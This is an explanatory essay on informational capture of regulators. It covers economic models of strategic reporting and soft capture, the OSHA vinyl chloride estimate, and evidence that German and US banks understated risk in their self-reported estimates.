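# Informational capture: how regulators are influenced when they depend on industry for expertise and access

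## What informational capture is and how it differs from learning from industry

Informational capture occurs when a regulator's decisions move towards a firm's interest because of what the firm tells the regulator, withholds from it or lets it see, with no payment or job involved. A US rule on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, shows how the conditions for it arise. In 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had to judge what it would cost chemical plants to limit their workers' exposure, and it relied on an estimate of $1 billion from industry consultants. The companies ended up spending between $228 million and $278 million, according to a 1995 congressional report cited in *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010).

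The people best placed to produce the number OSHA needed worked for the companies that would have to pay, and nobody in this account bribed an official.

### Kinds of capture

Informational capture falls under the broader term regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses that term for cases where an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This may produce a new rule that keeps competitors out, or lead officials to weaken or stop enforcing an existing rule.

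Industries can capture regulators in several ways. In capture by payment, a firm gives an official money, or something worth money, in return for a favourable decision. In capture by future jobs, the "revolving door", a firm offers the prospect of a well-paid post. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a firm may prefer this to a bribe because hiring openly shows other regulators that it rewards leniency. In capture by shared identity, which Engstrom (2013) discusses as "cognitive" and "cultural" capture, an industry leads regulators to think as it does.

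Sitaraman (2016), in *Reforming Regulation*, discusses informational capture alongside the revolving door and cultural capture. In Sitaraman's account, informational capture exists when most of the people who inform a regulator share the same perspective, and technically complex industries are especially prone to it because they hold most of the knowledge about their own practices. It is easy to confuse with cultural capture, but a rough way to tell them apart is to imagine giving the official the missing facts. An official who was only badly informed would change the decision, while one who has adopted the industry's outlook might not.

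Officials can be subject to informational capture without having any bad motive. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro (2012) argues that many officials want to protect the public as well as their own careers and budgets, which are the motives assumed in the standard economic explanation of capture. Industry can capture these officials too, Shapiro argues, by supplying most of what they hear. One piece of evidence is a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 39 rules on hazardous air pollutants at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Before publishing a proposed rule, the agency had on average 84 informal contacts about it with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry also submitted 81 percent of the formal comments on the average proposal.

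Shapiro explains why this matters partly through the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by the information that comes most readily to mind. An official who hears about compliance costs every week and about illness twice a year will probably overrate the costs, without caring any less about the people who fall ill. Shapiro expects such officials to adopt the industry's point of view over time, so informational capture can turn into cultural capture.

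### Who knows what

Economists usually model capture with three parties. The political principal is the legislature, minister or public on whose behalf the regulator gathers information. The regulator is the public body that must judge a firm or its product. The firm knows its own costs, technology and risks better than the other two do. In Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988), the principal is the US Congress, which can see what the firm produces and spends but lacks the time and expertise to find out how efficient the firm could be. Congress therefore depends on an agency, which investigates and learns either the truth about the firm's technology or nothing.

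Laffont and Tirole assume that whatever the agency finds is hard information, meaning evidence that the recipient can verify once it is shown, such as a chemical sample that a second laboratory can retest. The agency can hide a finding by telling Congress that the search turned up nothing, but it cannot invent one. Capture in their model is therefore a deal in which the firm rewards the agency for keeping quiet. Agrell and Gautier build their model on soft information, which consists of statements or estimates that the recipient cannot verify. A forecast of what a rule will cost over ten years is mostly soft. In their model, the principal can see that the regulator has handed in an assessment, but cannot tell how good it is or who really produced it.

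How good it is they measure by signal accuracy, the probability that an assessment matches the truth, which they write as μ. Take a firm whose costs are either low or high. If μ is 1, the assessment is always right; if μ is one half, it is no better than a coin toss. Let ν be the probability of low costs in the principal's eyes before any assessment arrives. After an assessment that points to low costs, Bayes' rule raises that probability to

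ν₁ = μν / (μν + (1 − μ)(1 − ν)).

If the principal starts with even odds, ν₁ equals μ. An assessment that is 90 percent accurate moves the principal's belief from 50 percent to 90 percent, one that is 60 percent accurate moves it to 60 percent, and one that is no better than a coin toss leaves it at 50 percent.

Accurate information about costs saves the principal money. Suppose a firm can make 100 units of something the public needs, at a cost of either $6 or $10 each. If the principal cannot tell which and must have all 100 units, it has to offer $1,000, since a high-cost firm would refuse anything less. If the true cost is $6, the firm keeps $400. Economists call this an information rent, because the firm earns it only by knowing something the principal does not. The principal can shrink the rent by ordering fewer units from a firm that reports high costs, which makes it less profitable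 for a low-cost firm to pose as a high-cost one. But if the costs really are high, the public then goes without units that were worth their price.

A principal employs a regulator to narrow the gap between what the firm knows and what the principal knows. In Agrell and Gautier's model, an efficient firm's expected rent falls as the regulator's signal becomes more accurate. The regulator is worth its cost only if its accuracy exceeds a threshold somewhere above one half. Below that threshold, the principal does better to decide uninformed.

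By the same reasoning, the firm has a motive to make the principal's information less accurate, because that raises the firm's expected rent. It may not have to reward anyone to do this. Price regulation is the simplest case. For a chemical company, the equivalent of the $400 might be a looser exposure limit.

### Why a decision that suits industry proves little

Regulators ought to learn from firms, which often have information that nobody else has. A regulator that refused to hear it would be closer to guessing. So when a decision suits the industry, the regulator may have been persuaded by a good argument. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complains that generations of researchers have found correlations between agencies' decisions and industries' wishes, but that few could rule out other explanations, such as a public interest that happens to coincide with the industry's.

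In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision. Many later writers attributed it to the quiet influence of existing stations that wanted to keep competitors out, but Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer look at the record turned up essentially no evidence of this.

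Wagner, Barnes and Peters found that 83 percent of the changes the EPA made on significant issues between the proposal and the final rule weakened the rule in some way, and that there were more such changes where industry had commented more. Capture could explain this pattern, but so could an agency proposing strict rules and then learning from the comments which requirements are unworkable. Shapiro calls the wider evidence mixed, since several other studies of rulemaking found no sign that heavy business participation led to weaker rules.

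Carpenter and Moss propose a standard of proof for such cases. Anyone who alleges capture should first state what the public interest is, specifically enough that others could show the statement to be mistaken. They should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they should show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Neither a motive nor a benefit to the industry is sufficient proof. This standard is very demanding. Carpenter and Moss think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry to the US airline market, comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find the industry's part in the shift hard to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture because they think false accusations are currently the more common mistake.

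Most US safety and environmental statutes require agencies to protect people as far as is reasonable, while industry can be expected to want as little regulation as possible. If an agency nevertheless keeps adopting the policies that industry favours, Shapiro would presume capture and put the burden on the agency to defend its choices. This presumption seems a sensible way to decide which agencies deserve a closer look, but it would be weak as a finding because it doesn't explain why the agency and industry agree.

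Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that the word "capture" does harm because it leads people to condemn a close relationship between regulator and industry before they have looked at the results. Her main example is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which since 1975 has let airlines and their staff report safety problems in return for a waiver of penalties. The programme brought in about 900,000 reports, with information that the agency could not have got otherwise, though a cynic could call it capture because airlines escape punishment for violations. Reiss admits that she cannot show that the programme caused the fall in fatal accidents, which had many causes.

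Reiss also acknowledges that closeness can do harm. An inspector at the same agency apparently warned in 2003 of cracks in Southwest Airlines planes, but nothing happened because the official overseeing the airline's maintenance was too close to its senior managers. Reiss looks for a clear line between good collaboration and capture but does not find one. Good collaboration is supposed to include outside groups as well as industry, but such groups are not always available. Industry is not supposed to dominate the partnership, but dominance is a matter of degree. Good collaboration is also supposed to turn out well, which nobody can know until afterwards.

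A formal model gives her position some support. In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, an interest group has more reason to produce information that improves the policy if it has some chance of swaying the official. The principal then does best with an official who is open to such influence but starts out more opposed to the group than the principal is. Nolan McCarty argues, in a chapter that Moss and Carpenter summarise, that regulators in complex fields may seem to favour industry even when they pursue the public interest, because they need its specialised knowledge. In his account, the public may be better off with such regulation than with a ban or no regulation.

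### What the standard requires in an informational case

Reiss and McCarty are right that dependence on a firm's information is not capture in itself. Dependence becomes capture when the information moves a decision away from the one a well-informed regulator would have made, rather than toward it. Applying Carpenter and Moss's standard to an informational case therefore largely means asking what the same regulator, with the same legal mandate, would have decided with better information. If the decision would have been the same, the evidence may have been one-sided, but it did not shift the decision.

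Whether a regulator is better off relying on a firm's expertise depends on the alternative. Suppose that the firm's assessment is right 60 percent of the time, and that the regulator's own study would have been right 90 percent of the time. The firm's help leaves the regulator better informed than if it knew nothing, but worse informed than if it had done the study. Two observers can therefore describe the same relationship as collaboration or as capture, each with some justification. The fairer comparison is with what the regulator could have learned at a justifiable cost, since no regulator has perfect information.

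The vinyl chloride estimate shows how difficult it is to establish informational capture. The public interest is fairly easy to state, because OSHA's legal mandate is to assure safe working conditions "so far as possible". The cost estimate was about four times too high, but that does not prove it changed policy. One would have to show that OSHA would have set a stricter limit, or acted sooner, had it expected a cost of $250 million. The reason for the error is also unclear. The consultants may have slanted the estimate, or companies may have found cheaper methods once the rule forced them to look. The congressional report found similar overestimates for cotton dust, lead, ethylene oxide and formaldehyde, which makes random error unlikely but is consistent with either of the other explanations.

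Of the parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard, intent fits informational cases least well. Engineers may give cautious figures and managers may pass on the most cautious ones, without anyone planning to mislead the regulator. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, but the decision still shifts, and an independent estimate would correct it whether or not anyone meant harm. It therefore makes sense to define informational capture by what moved the decision, and to treat intent as a separate question that matters mainly for blame.

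A firm can influence a decision in this way through four mechanisms. It can report the true findings that help it and omit the rest. It can provide a finished analysis, which the regulator passes on because producing its own would be costly; Agrell and Gautier call this soft capture. It can supply more material, or more complex material, than officials and rival groups can check, which Wagner calls information capture. Finally, if the firm cooperates voluntarily, it can stop cooperating, which gives the regulator a reason to be lenient. Government bodies that test AI models with the developers' consent face the same problem.

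## How a firm shapes a regulator's beliefs by choosing what to report

A firm can mislead a regulator without stating anything false, by choosing which findings to report and how precisely to report them. How well this works depends on whether the regulator can verify the reports and how well the regulator understands the firm's motives. Economists have one standard model for reports the regulator cannot verify and another for those it can. In both, a regulator who fully understands the firm's motives may learn less than the firm knows, but does not underestimate risk on average. However, in the largest study of banks that calculate part of their own capital requirements, the banks' reports of risk were too low on average, and the rules did not correct for this.

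### Reports that the regulator cannot verify

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of soft information. An informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender could be a chemical company that knows how dangerous its product is, and the receiver a regulator that will write a rule to match its estimate of the danger. Economists call this "cheap talk" because sending a message costs nothing, whether it is true or false.

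Suppose the risk is a number from 0 to 1, and the regulator considers every value equally likely before it hears from the firm. The regulator wants its estimate to equal the true risk, while the firm wants the estimate to be lower by a fixed amount, b. If b is 1/20, a firm whose true risk is 0.60 would like the regulator to estimate 0.55. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the regulator's estimate and the estimate that side wants.

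A firm like this wants the regulator's estimate to be slightly below the truth, but an estimate far below it would hurt the firm as well. For instance, a manufacturer might want a slightly looser rule but fear the lawsuits that would follow if the regulator left a dangerous product unregulated.

Even a conflict this small means the regulator cannot believe exact reports. If the regulator took numbers literally, a firm whose true value is 0.60 would report 0.55. A regulator who knows b would expect this and add 0.05 to any report. The firm would then report 0.50, and the regulator would add 0.10. Whatever correction the regulator applies, the firm gains by lowering its number a little further.

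Vague reports can remain credible because they prevent a firm from understating a risk only slightly. Suppose the firm can say only "low", "medium" or "high", each word covers a band of risks, and the regulator takes the midpoint of that band as its estimate. A firm that wants a slightly lower estimate must then choose between reporting truthfully and getting a much lower one. If the next band down is far enough away, the firm will prefer to report truthfully.

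The borders between the bands follow from this choice. Take a firm whose risk x lies exactly on a border. It must be indifferent between the two words, since otherwise firms just to one side of the border would switch to the other word and the border would move. The firm wants an estimate of x − b. If the band below has width L and the band above has width U, the two midpoints lie at x − L/2 and x + U/2. For both to be equally far from x − b,

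L/2 − b = U/2 + b, and so U = L − 4b.

Each band is therefore narrower than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 when b is 1/20. Three bands that fill the range from 0 to 1 must have widths of 8/15, 5/15 and 2/15, with borders at 8/15 (about 0.53) and 13/15 (about 0.87). Four bands cannot fit, because the top one would need a negative width. Dean (2017) derives the same borders from a general formula in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*.

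With these bands, "low" produces an estimate of about 0.27, "medium" 0.70 and "high" 0.93. The firm at 0.60 wants an estimate of 0.55. "Low" would put the estimate 0.28 below that, and "medium" puts it only 0.15 above, so the firm truthfully says "medium".

"Low" is the word the firm would most like the regulator to believe, and it is also the vaguest. It covers more than half of the range, so a regulator who hears it cannot tell a risk of 0.02 from one of 0.50. "High" narrows the risk to a band of 0.13. Companies sometimes call a hazard "low" without giving a figure, which fits this pattern, although they may have other reasons for being vague.

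The usual measure of what the regulator has learned is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between its estimate and the truth. With no message, the regulator would guess 0.50 every time and have a mean squared error of 0.083. With three bands, the error falls to 0.016. The results for other values of b are below.

| b, the discount the firm wants | Most bands possible | Risks covered by the "lowest" message | Regulator's mean squared error |
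|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.083 |

Once b reaches 1/4, there is no equilibrium with even two bands. The firm would say "low" whatever the truth was, and the regulator would learn nothing. The figures in the table are the best the two sides can achieve. As Dean points out, there is always another equilibrium in which the firm picks messages at random and the regulator ignores them, and nothing in the model rules it out. Crawford and Sobel proved under much more general assumptions that the sender reveals only a band. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

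The regulator in this model interprets reports correctly, so its estimate after hearing "low" is the true average risk of firms that say "low". That estimate is about half the real risk of a firm at 0.50, but more than five times the real risk of a firm at 0.05. The vagueness also hurts the firm. Averaged over all the risks it might have, its loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if it could bind itself to report the exact truth. A firm might therefore welcome an audit that made its reports believable, at least before it knew what the audit would find.

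Vague reports alone make decisions less accurate without favouring the firm on average. Decisions shift in the firm's favour if the regulator takes reports literally or underestimates b. A regulator that believed every number would make estimates 0.05 too low, a mild form of informational capture. Its estimates would still be more accurate than a wary regulator's, with a mean squared error of about 0.0025 instead of 0.016, because a firm that expects to be believed reveals everything except the discount. So if the firm's interest is close to the public's, a credulous regulator may do less harm than a wary one, though it can't tell from the reports alone how large the discount is.

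### Evidence that the regulator can verify

Much of what firms report is hard information, which they can withhold but not forge. Suppose a company has a laboratory result that settles how large a risk is, and it wants the regulator to estimate that risk as low as possible. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) introduced the argument, made in repeated steps, that the company will end up showing nearly everything, including bad results.

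If a regulator treats silence as uninformative and keeps its starting estimate of 0.50, every firm with a result below 0.50 gains by reporting it. Only firms above 0.50 stay silent, and their average risk is 0.75. A regulator that works this out will raise its estimate for silent firms to 0.75. Firms between 0.50 and 0.75 then gain by reporting their results, because their true risk is lower than the regulator assumes. The remaining silent firms have an average risk of 0.875, so the next group reports and the average rises again. This process, which economists call "unravelling", stops only when a silent firm can expect the regulator to assume a risk of 1.

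The same argument covers statements that are true but incomplete. If the firm proves only that its risk is below 0.90, the regulator can ask why it didn't prove a lower figure, and assume the risk is 0.90. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, apply this reasoning to a decision-maker who hears from a single interested party. By always assuming the worst that the evidence allows, the decision-maker can reach the same decision as if it knew everything the party knows, even without a second party with opposed interests.

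This result depends on strong assumptions. The regulator has to know which facts matter, to notice when one is missing, and what the firm wants it to believe. It also has to be willing to act on a firm's silence, which may be hard for an official who must give reasons that a court will accept. If the regulator instead treats silence as uninformative, firms with a risk below 0.50 report their results and all the others withhold them. The regulator then assumes a risk of 0.50 for the silent firms, whose average risk is 0.75. Unlike the vague messages in Crawford and Sobel's model, this selective reporting biases decisions towards the firm.

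The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the regulator knows the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price without harming the business. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. A firm can likewise withhold unfavorable evidence from a regulator that does not know whether the firm has any.

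Suppose there is a probability of one half that the firm holds a test result, and that the firm cannot prove it has none. The firm will show results below some cut-off t and hide those above it. A silent firm may then be one of two kinds. With probability 1/2 it has no result, and its average risk is 0.50. With probability (1 − t)/2 it is hiding a result above t, and its average risk is (1 + t)/2. The regulator's estimate after silence is the average of the two, weighted by these probabilities:

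(2 − t²) / (2(2 − t)).

At the cut-off, the firm does equally well whether it shows or hides the result, so this estimate must equal t. That gives t² − 4t + 2 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

The firm therefore hides every risk above 0.586, and the regulator's estimate after silence is also 0.586, even when the firm has a result that puts the risk at 0.95. The regulator knows that some silent firms are hiding a result, but about 71 percent of them have none, and it cannot tell which. Its estimate is again right on average, because it is too low for the firms that are hiding a result and too high for the others as a group, which include low-risk firms that would prove their risk is low if they had a result to report.

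Even a little doubt about whether the firm has a result gives it considerable protection. If the probability that it has one rises from one half to 90 percent, the firm still hides every risk above 0.76. At 99 percent, it hides those above 0.91. A firm that expects bad results therefore has a reason to keep the testing programme itself private, as well as any bad results.

A firm's test results can also mislead a regulator that does not know how many tests the firm ran. Suppose a product's true risk is 0.60, and each test is right on average but typically off by about 0.10 in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve and the firm runs five tests but submits only the lowest result, that result will average about 0.48. Each test is genuine, and a second laboratory could confirm how it was done. A regulator that knew about all five could allow for the selection, but one that believes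 it has seen the only test will underestimate the risk.

Real reports often fall between the two models. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik sorts most earlier theory into the same two groups, one in which people can withhold information but not lie and one in which they can lie without consequence. He then studies senders who can misreport but face consequences for it. For example, nobody can verify a bank's estimate of how likely a borrower is to default when the bank makes it, but defaults accumulate over the years, and a bank whose estimates keep proving too low can expect trouble.

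### Banks that estimate their own risks

Banks fund their loans partly with their shareholders' money, called capital or equity, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators set a minimum, and banks often want to hold less than regulators would like. Under Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in 2007, regulators began to let large banks calculate part of the requirement with their own models, so that riskier loans would need more capital than safe ones. The bank estimates each business borrower's probability of default within the next year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needs for the loan.

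*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tests whether banks reported honestly, using Germany's gradual introduction of the system as something close to an experiment. Of the 1,603 German banks in the sample, 45 applied to use their own models. Bank supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could apply it to a group of loans, and this took years. In the meantime, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimate of the probability of default and others whose requirement was fixed. The bank reported an estimate for both groups, but a low estimate saved it money only on the first.

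Behn and colleagues compared these reports with what happened to the loans from 2008 to 2012, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

| | Estimate determined the capital requirement | Capital requirement was fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly observations of loans | 237,985 | 59,000 |
| Average reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
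| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks reported less risk on loans where the estimate determined how much capital they had to hold, but those loans defaulted more often than the others. The estimates for the other loans were slightly too high. Differences between the borrowers in the two groups could have explained the gap, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that had borrowed from two or more of the banks, with a loan in each group. These banks were all estimating the probability that the same firm would default, yet in the same year their estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they determined capital.

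The errors were largest for the loans where they saved the banks the most capital. Under the formula that sets capital requirements, lowering a small estimated probability of default saves more capital than lowering a large one by the same amount. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated probability of default was 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent defaulted, about nine times as many. The banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, but would have needed €6.10 if they had used the actual default rate. Across all the loans under the new system, the capital shortfall was roughly €34.7 billion, or 76 percent of what the rules required against the unsecured lending. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same firm than banks with more.

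The models that determined capital were slightly better than the others at identifying which borrowers would default, but their estimates were too low overall, so poor modelling does not explain this pattern well. The gap appeared in new lending, while estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when a group of loans moved to the new system. Among loans under the new system, estimates for those made in the year after the reform understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for those made the year before. Loans with a fixed capital requirement showed no such difference.

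A bank could not change an approved model without permission, but it could influence the model's inputs, which include judgements such as how well a borrower's managers run the firm. Behn and colleagues suggest that the reform gave banks less reason to record an unfavourable judgement, because doing so would now raise the capital requirement. If so, the banks misled their supervisors mostly by leaving out unfavourable judgements, and such omissions are very hard to find.

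The risk estimates for new loans could be too low even if every bank reported exactly what its model produced. Banks' models will sometimes disagree about a borrower, and the bank with the most optimistic model is likely to offer the best terms and win the loan. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they doubt that it fully explains the low estimates. Banks charged higher interest rates on the loans that they reported as safer, even to the same firm in the same year, which suggests that their lending staff knew more about the risk than the reports contained. The rates are available only for a smaller sample, and Behn and colleagues had to work them out from repayments and company accounts.

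Plosser and Santos (2014) found similar evidence in the United States. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, they studied syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower, so each bank has to rate the same loan. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of risk. Individual banks also gave lower estimates at times when they had less capital, so permanent differences in optimism between banks can't fully explain the result. Across whole loan portfolios, banks' estimates of the probability of default differed by as much as one percentage point.

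The journal version of the study, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, adds that the link with capital was stronger for large, risky or opaque loans. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained loan prices less well, which suggests that those estimates contained less information. This fits the German finding about interest rates.

Banks can honestly disagree about the risk of a loan. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, compared nine large US banks' risk estimates for loans they shared. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks set their probabilities of default systematically higher or lower than the others, so much of the spread looks like ordinary disagreement about borrowers. In the other studies, the evidence against the banks is that their estimates fall as the benefit of a low estimate grows.

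Misreporting is easier to detect in banks' trading, where the outcome is known within a day. Banks report a "value at risk", an estimate of how much they could lose on their holdings of shares, bonds and currencies. At the usual 99 percent level, the loss on a given day should exceed the reported figure only one day in a hundred. Regulators multiply this figure by √10 to cover a ten-day period, then by at least three to get the capital requirement. With a multiplier of three, a bank that reports a value at risk of $100 million needs about $949 million of capital. If it reports $80 million instead, it needs about $759 million, which is $190 million less.

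The penalty for such an understatement comes later. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses will exceed the understated figure on about three days in a hundred instead of one, or about eight days in a 250-day trading year. Under the Basel rules, a bank with more than four such "exceptions" in a year faces a higher multiplier, which rises from three to a maximum of four at ten exceptions. A bank that is short of capital today may accept this risk because capital may be easier to raise by the time the penalty arrives, and if markets stay calm, nobody may ever notice the understatement.

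Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks behave like this. They collected 497 quarterly observations from figures that 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe published between 2002 and 2013. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank that reports honestly and accurately should average 0.63 exceptions. The overall average was close to this, at 0.54, but it varied widely by period. It was 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards, so the banks overstated their risks in calm years and understated them during the crisis.

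A sudden crisis could produce such figures even if banks reported honestly, because losses in volatile markets can exceed honest estimates. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own record. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, an increase of about twice the sample average. Greater risk-taking would not explain this increase, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, and losses should still exceed that figure only one day in a hundred.

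The banks that lost capital in the crisis may also have happened to have the worst models. To deal with this, Begley and colleagues used the jump in the penalty between four and five exceptions. A bank with four has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty and has less to lose. Model quality should hardly differ between the two, yet banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Although the sample included only 16 banks, this is fairly good evidence that the penalties influenced what the banks reported.

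Banks can report a low risk figure without falsifying anything. They choose, among other things, how many years of past prices to use and how to simulate future ones, and several choices may be defensible. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on these choices and found that banks with little equity tended to use less conservative methods. Begley and colleagues similarly found that the reported risk of banks with low equity followed past market volatility less closely. A supervisor examining any one of these methods might well have found it reasonable.

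### Whether the supervisors were deceived

These studies make a strong case that banks reported less risk when doing so benefited them. They contain much less evidence about what the regulators believed. In the German case, however, the reports did affect a decision, because the rules used a formula to convert the banks' estimates into capital requirements. The regulators had designed that formula on the assumption that estimates would match actual defaults on average. With accurate estimates, the same rules would have required more capital. This shows what the same regulator would have decided with better information more directly than is possible in most cases, including vinyl chloride. The comparison relies on defaults that nobody could have known in advance, but the estimates were too low in every year from 2008 to 2012, through both a downturn and a recovery.

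The formula also helps explain why the banks did better than models of strategic reporting predict. The regulator in Crawford and Sobel's model discounts a firm's reports because it knows the firm's motive. A German supervisor could reject a bank's model or demand changes to it, but once it approved the model, the estimates went into the formula at face value.

Behn and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with the supervisors being either naive or captured. The large banks gained a good deal from the system, increasing their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that stayed with fixed requirements, as one would expect if they had influence over their supervisors. But the largest of the 45 banks understated defaults less than the smaller ones did.

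The supervisors' task was also difficult. They were checking hundreds of models one at a time, each with far fewer loans than the full register, and it takes years of defaults to show that an estimate of 0.06 percent is too low. They did not see the interest rates the banks charged, so they could not have made one of the most revealing comparisons. The effect was smaller for German firms with a public credit rating, which gave supervisors something to compare the banks' estimates with, although there were very few such firms.

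Supervisors may also have noticed the low estimates and let them pass, either to encourage banks to adopt the new system or to support lending. Behn and colleagues think this unlikely, because senior officials later described the flaws as a problem and the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, tightened the rules. But officials who tolerated the practice in 2008 might have said the same once it became embarrassing. Loan data cannot settle the question without the supervisors' own files, which might show whether anyone queried the estimates and what happened when they did.

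## When the regulator passes on the firm's analysis instead of producing its own

The German supervisors at least examined the banks' models before accepting the results. In soft capture, the regulator gives the political principal the firm's analysis instead of producing its own. Agrell and Gautier use a model to explain why this can happen even when the firm offers the regulator nothing but the analysis, and why a principal who knows about it may let it continue.

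### How both sides gain without a deal

The firm in the model has either low or high costs, and only the firm knows which. Before buying the firm's output, the principal hires a regulator to estimate those costs. The regulator can do its own study, which costs m and produces a signal with accuracy μR. The firm can also give the regulator a ready-made analysis for free, but with a lower accuracy, μF, for instance because the firm chose a method or data that blur the result. The principal cannot tell the two analyses apart, so it can pay the regulator only for delivering one, and it pays m, just enough to cover the cost of a study.

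A regulator that forwards the firm's analysis keeps the payment it would otherwise have spent entirely on its own study. A low-cost firm also gains, because its information rent grows as the principal's information gets worse. A high-cost firm earns no rent in either case. The regulator and the firm each do what suits them regardless of what the other does, so neither has to promise anything.

In the older models, the firm instead pays for the regulator's silence. Such a deal is illegal, so neither side can enforce it in court, and the payment may leave traces. Agrell and Gautier (2012), in *Rethinking regulatory capture*, observe that bribes and promised jobs are uncommon in practice, as are the remedies economists propose against them. Studies that industry commissions and gives away are very common.

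Using the firm's analysis may save the regulator time as well as money. Governments often want detailed technical rules by a fixed date, and an official can meet that deadline by adopting the industry's draft. The firm is also less likely to appeal against a decision based on its own figures. Agrell and Gautier see some support for this in Leaver's research on US state utility commissions, which found that firms earned higher rents when regulators served short terms. A regulator with little time left may be unable to finish a study and unwilling to risk a public dispute, though short terms could also favour firms for other reasons.

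### A worked example

Suppose q units of the firm's product are worth 10q − q²/2 to the public. Each unit costs the firm either 2 or 4 to make, with equal probability. The regulator's study costs 0.1 and is right 70 percent of the time, and the firm's analysis is right 60 percent of the time.

One more unit is worth 10 − q to the public, so a principal that knew the firm's costs would order 8 units from a low-cost firm and 6 from a high-cost one. Since it doesn't know, it offers two contracts and lets the firm choose. A low-cost firm could pose as a high-cost one and earn 2 on every unit, so the principal has to pay it that much to choose the larger order. To keep this rent down, the principal orders fewer than 6 units from a firm that chooses the high-cost contract. If ν is the probability it assigns to low costs, the best order is

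q = 6 − 2ν/(1 − ν).

With no signal, ν is one half and the order is 4 units, which gives a low-cost firm a profit of 8. If the regulator's own study indicates low costs, ν rises to 0.7 and the order falls to 1.33 units. If the study indicates high costs, the order rises to 5.14 units. A low-cost firm gets the smaller order 70 percent of the time, so its expected profit is 0.7 × 2.67 + 0.3 × 10.29, or 4.95.

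| | No signal | Firm's analysis | Regulator's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| High-cost order if the signal points to low costs | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| High-cost order if the signal points to high costs | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.14 |
| Low-cost firm's expected profit | 8.00 | 7.33 | 4.95 |
| Principal's surplus before paying the regulator | 20.00 | 20.17 | 20.76 |

The principal pays the regulator 0.1 either way, but is left with 20.66 if the regulator does the study and 20.07 if it forwards the firm's analysis instead.

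That figure assumes that the principal knows the regulator is passing on the firm's analysis and gives the report less weight. A principal that believed it was reading the regulator's own study would set its orders as if the signal were 70 percent accurate. Its surplus after paying the regulator would then be only 19.75, less than it would get with no regulator. The low-cost firm would make 5.71, more than it makes under an honest regulator but less than the 7.33 it makes when the principal is aware of the capture. A firm in this position therefore has no reason to hide that regulators rely on its work.

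### The principal's three options

A principal that knows about soft capture can do without the regulator, tolerate the capture, or pay enough to make the regulator do its own study. The last option is expensive because the principal can't pay directly for the quality of the study. But the firm's choice of contract eventually reveals its costs, so the principal can reward the regulator whenever the assessment turns out to have been right.

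In the example, doing the study raises the regulator's chance of the reward from 60 to 70 percent. The study costs 0.1, so the reward must be at least

0.1 / (0.7 − 0.6) = 1.0,

ten times the cost of the work. The 2010 working paper treats this whole amount as the principal's expected payment. That leaves a surplus of at most 19.76, and the principal does better to tolerate capture, which leaves 20.07.

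This overstates the cost of independence, because the regulator earns the reward only when its assessment is right. At 70 percent accuracy the expected payment is 0.70, which leaves the principal with 20.06, almost the same as it gets by tolerating capture. If the principal also had to outbid a bribe from the firm, it would need to offer more, and would then do clearly better by tolerating capture.

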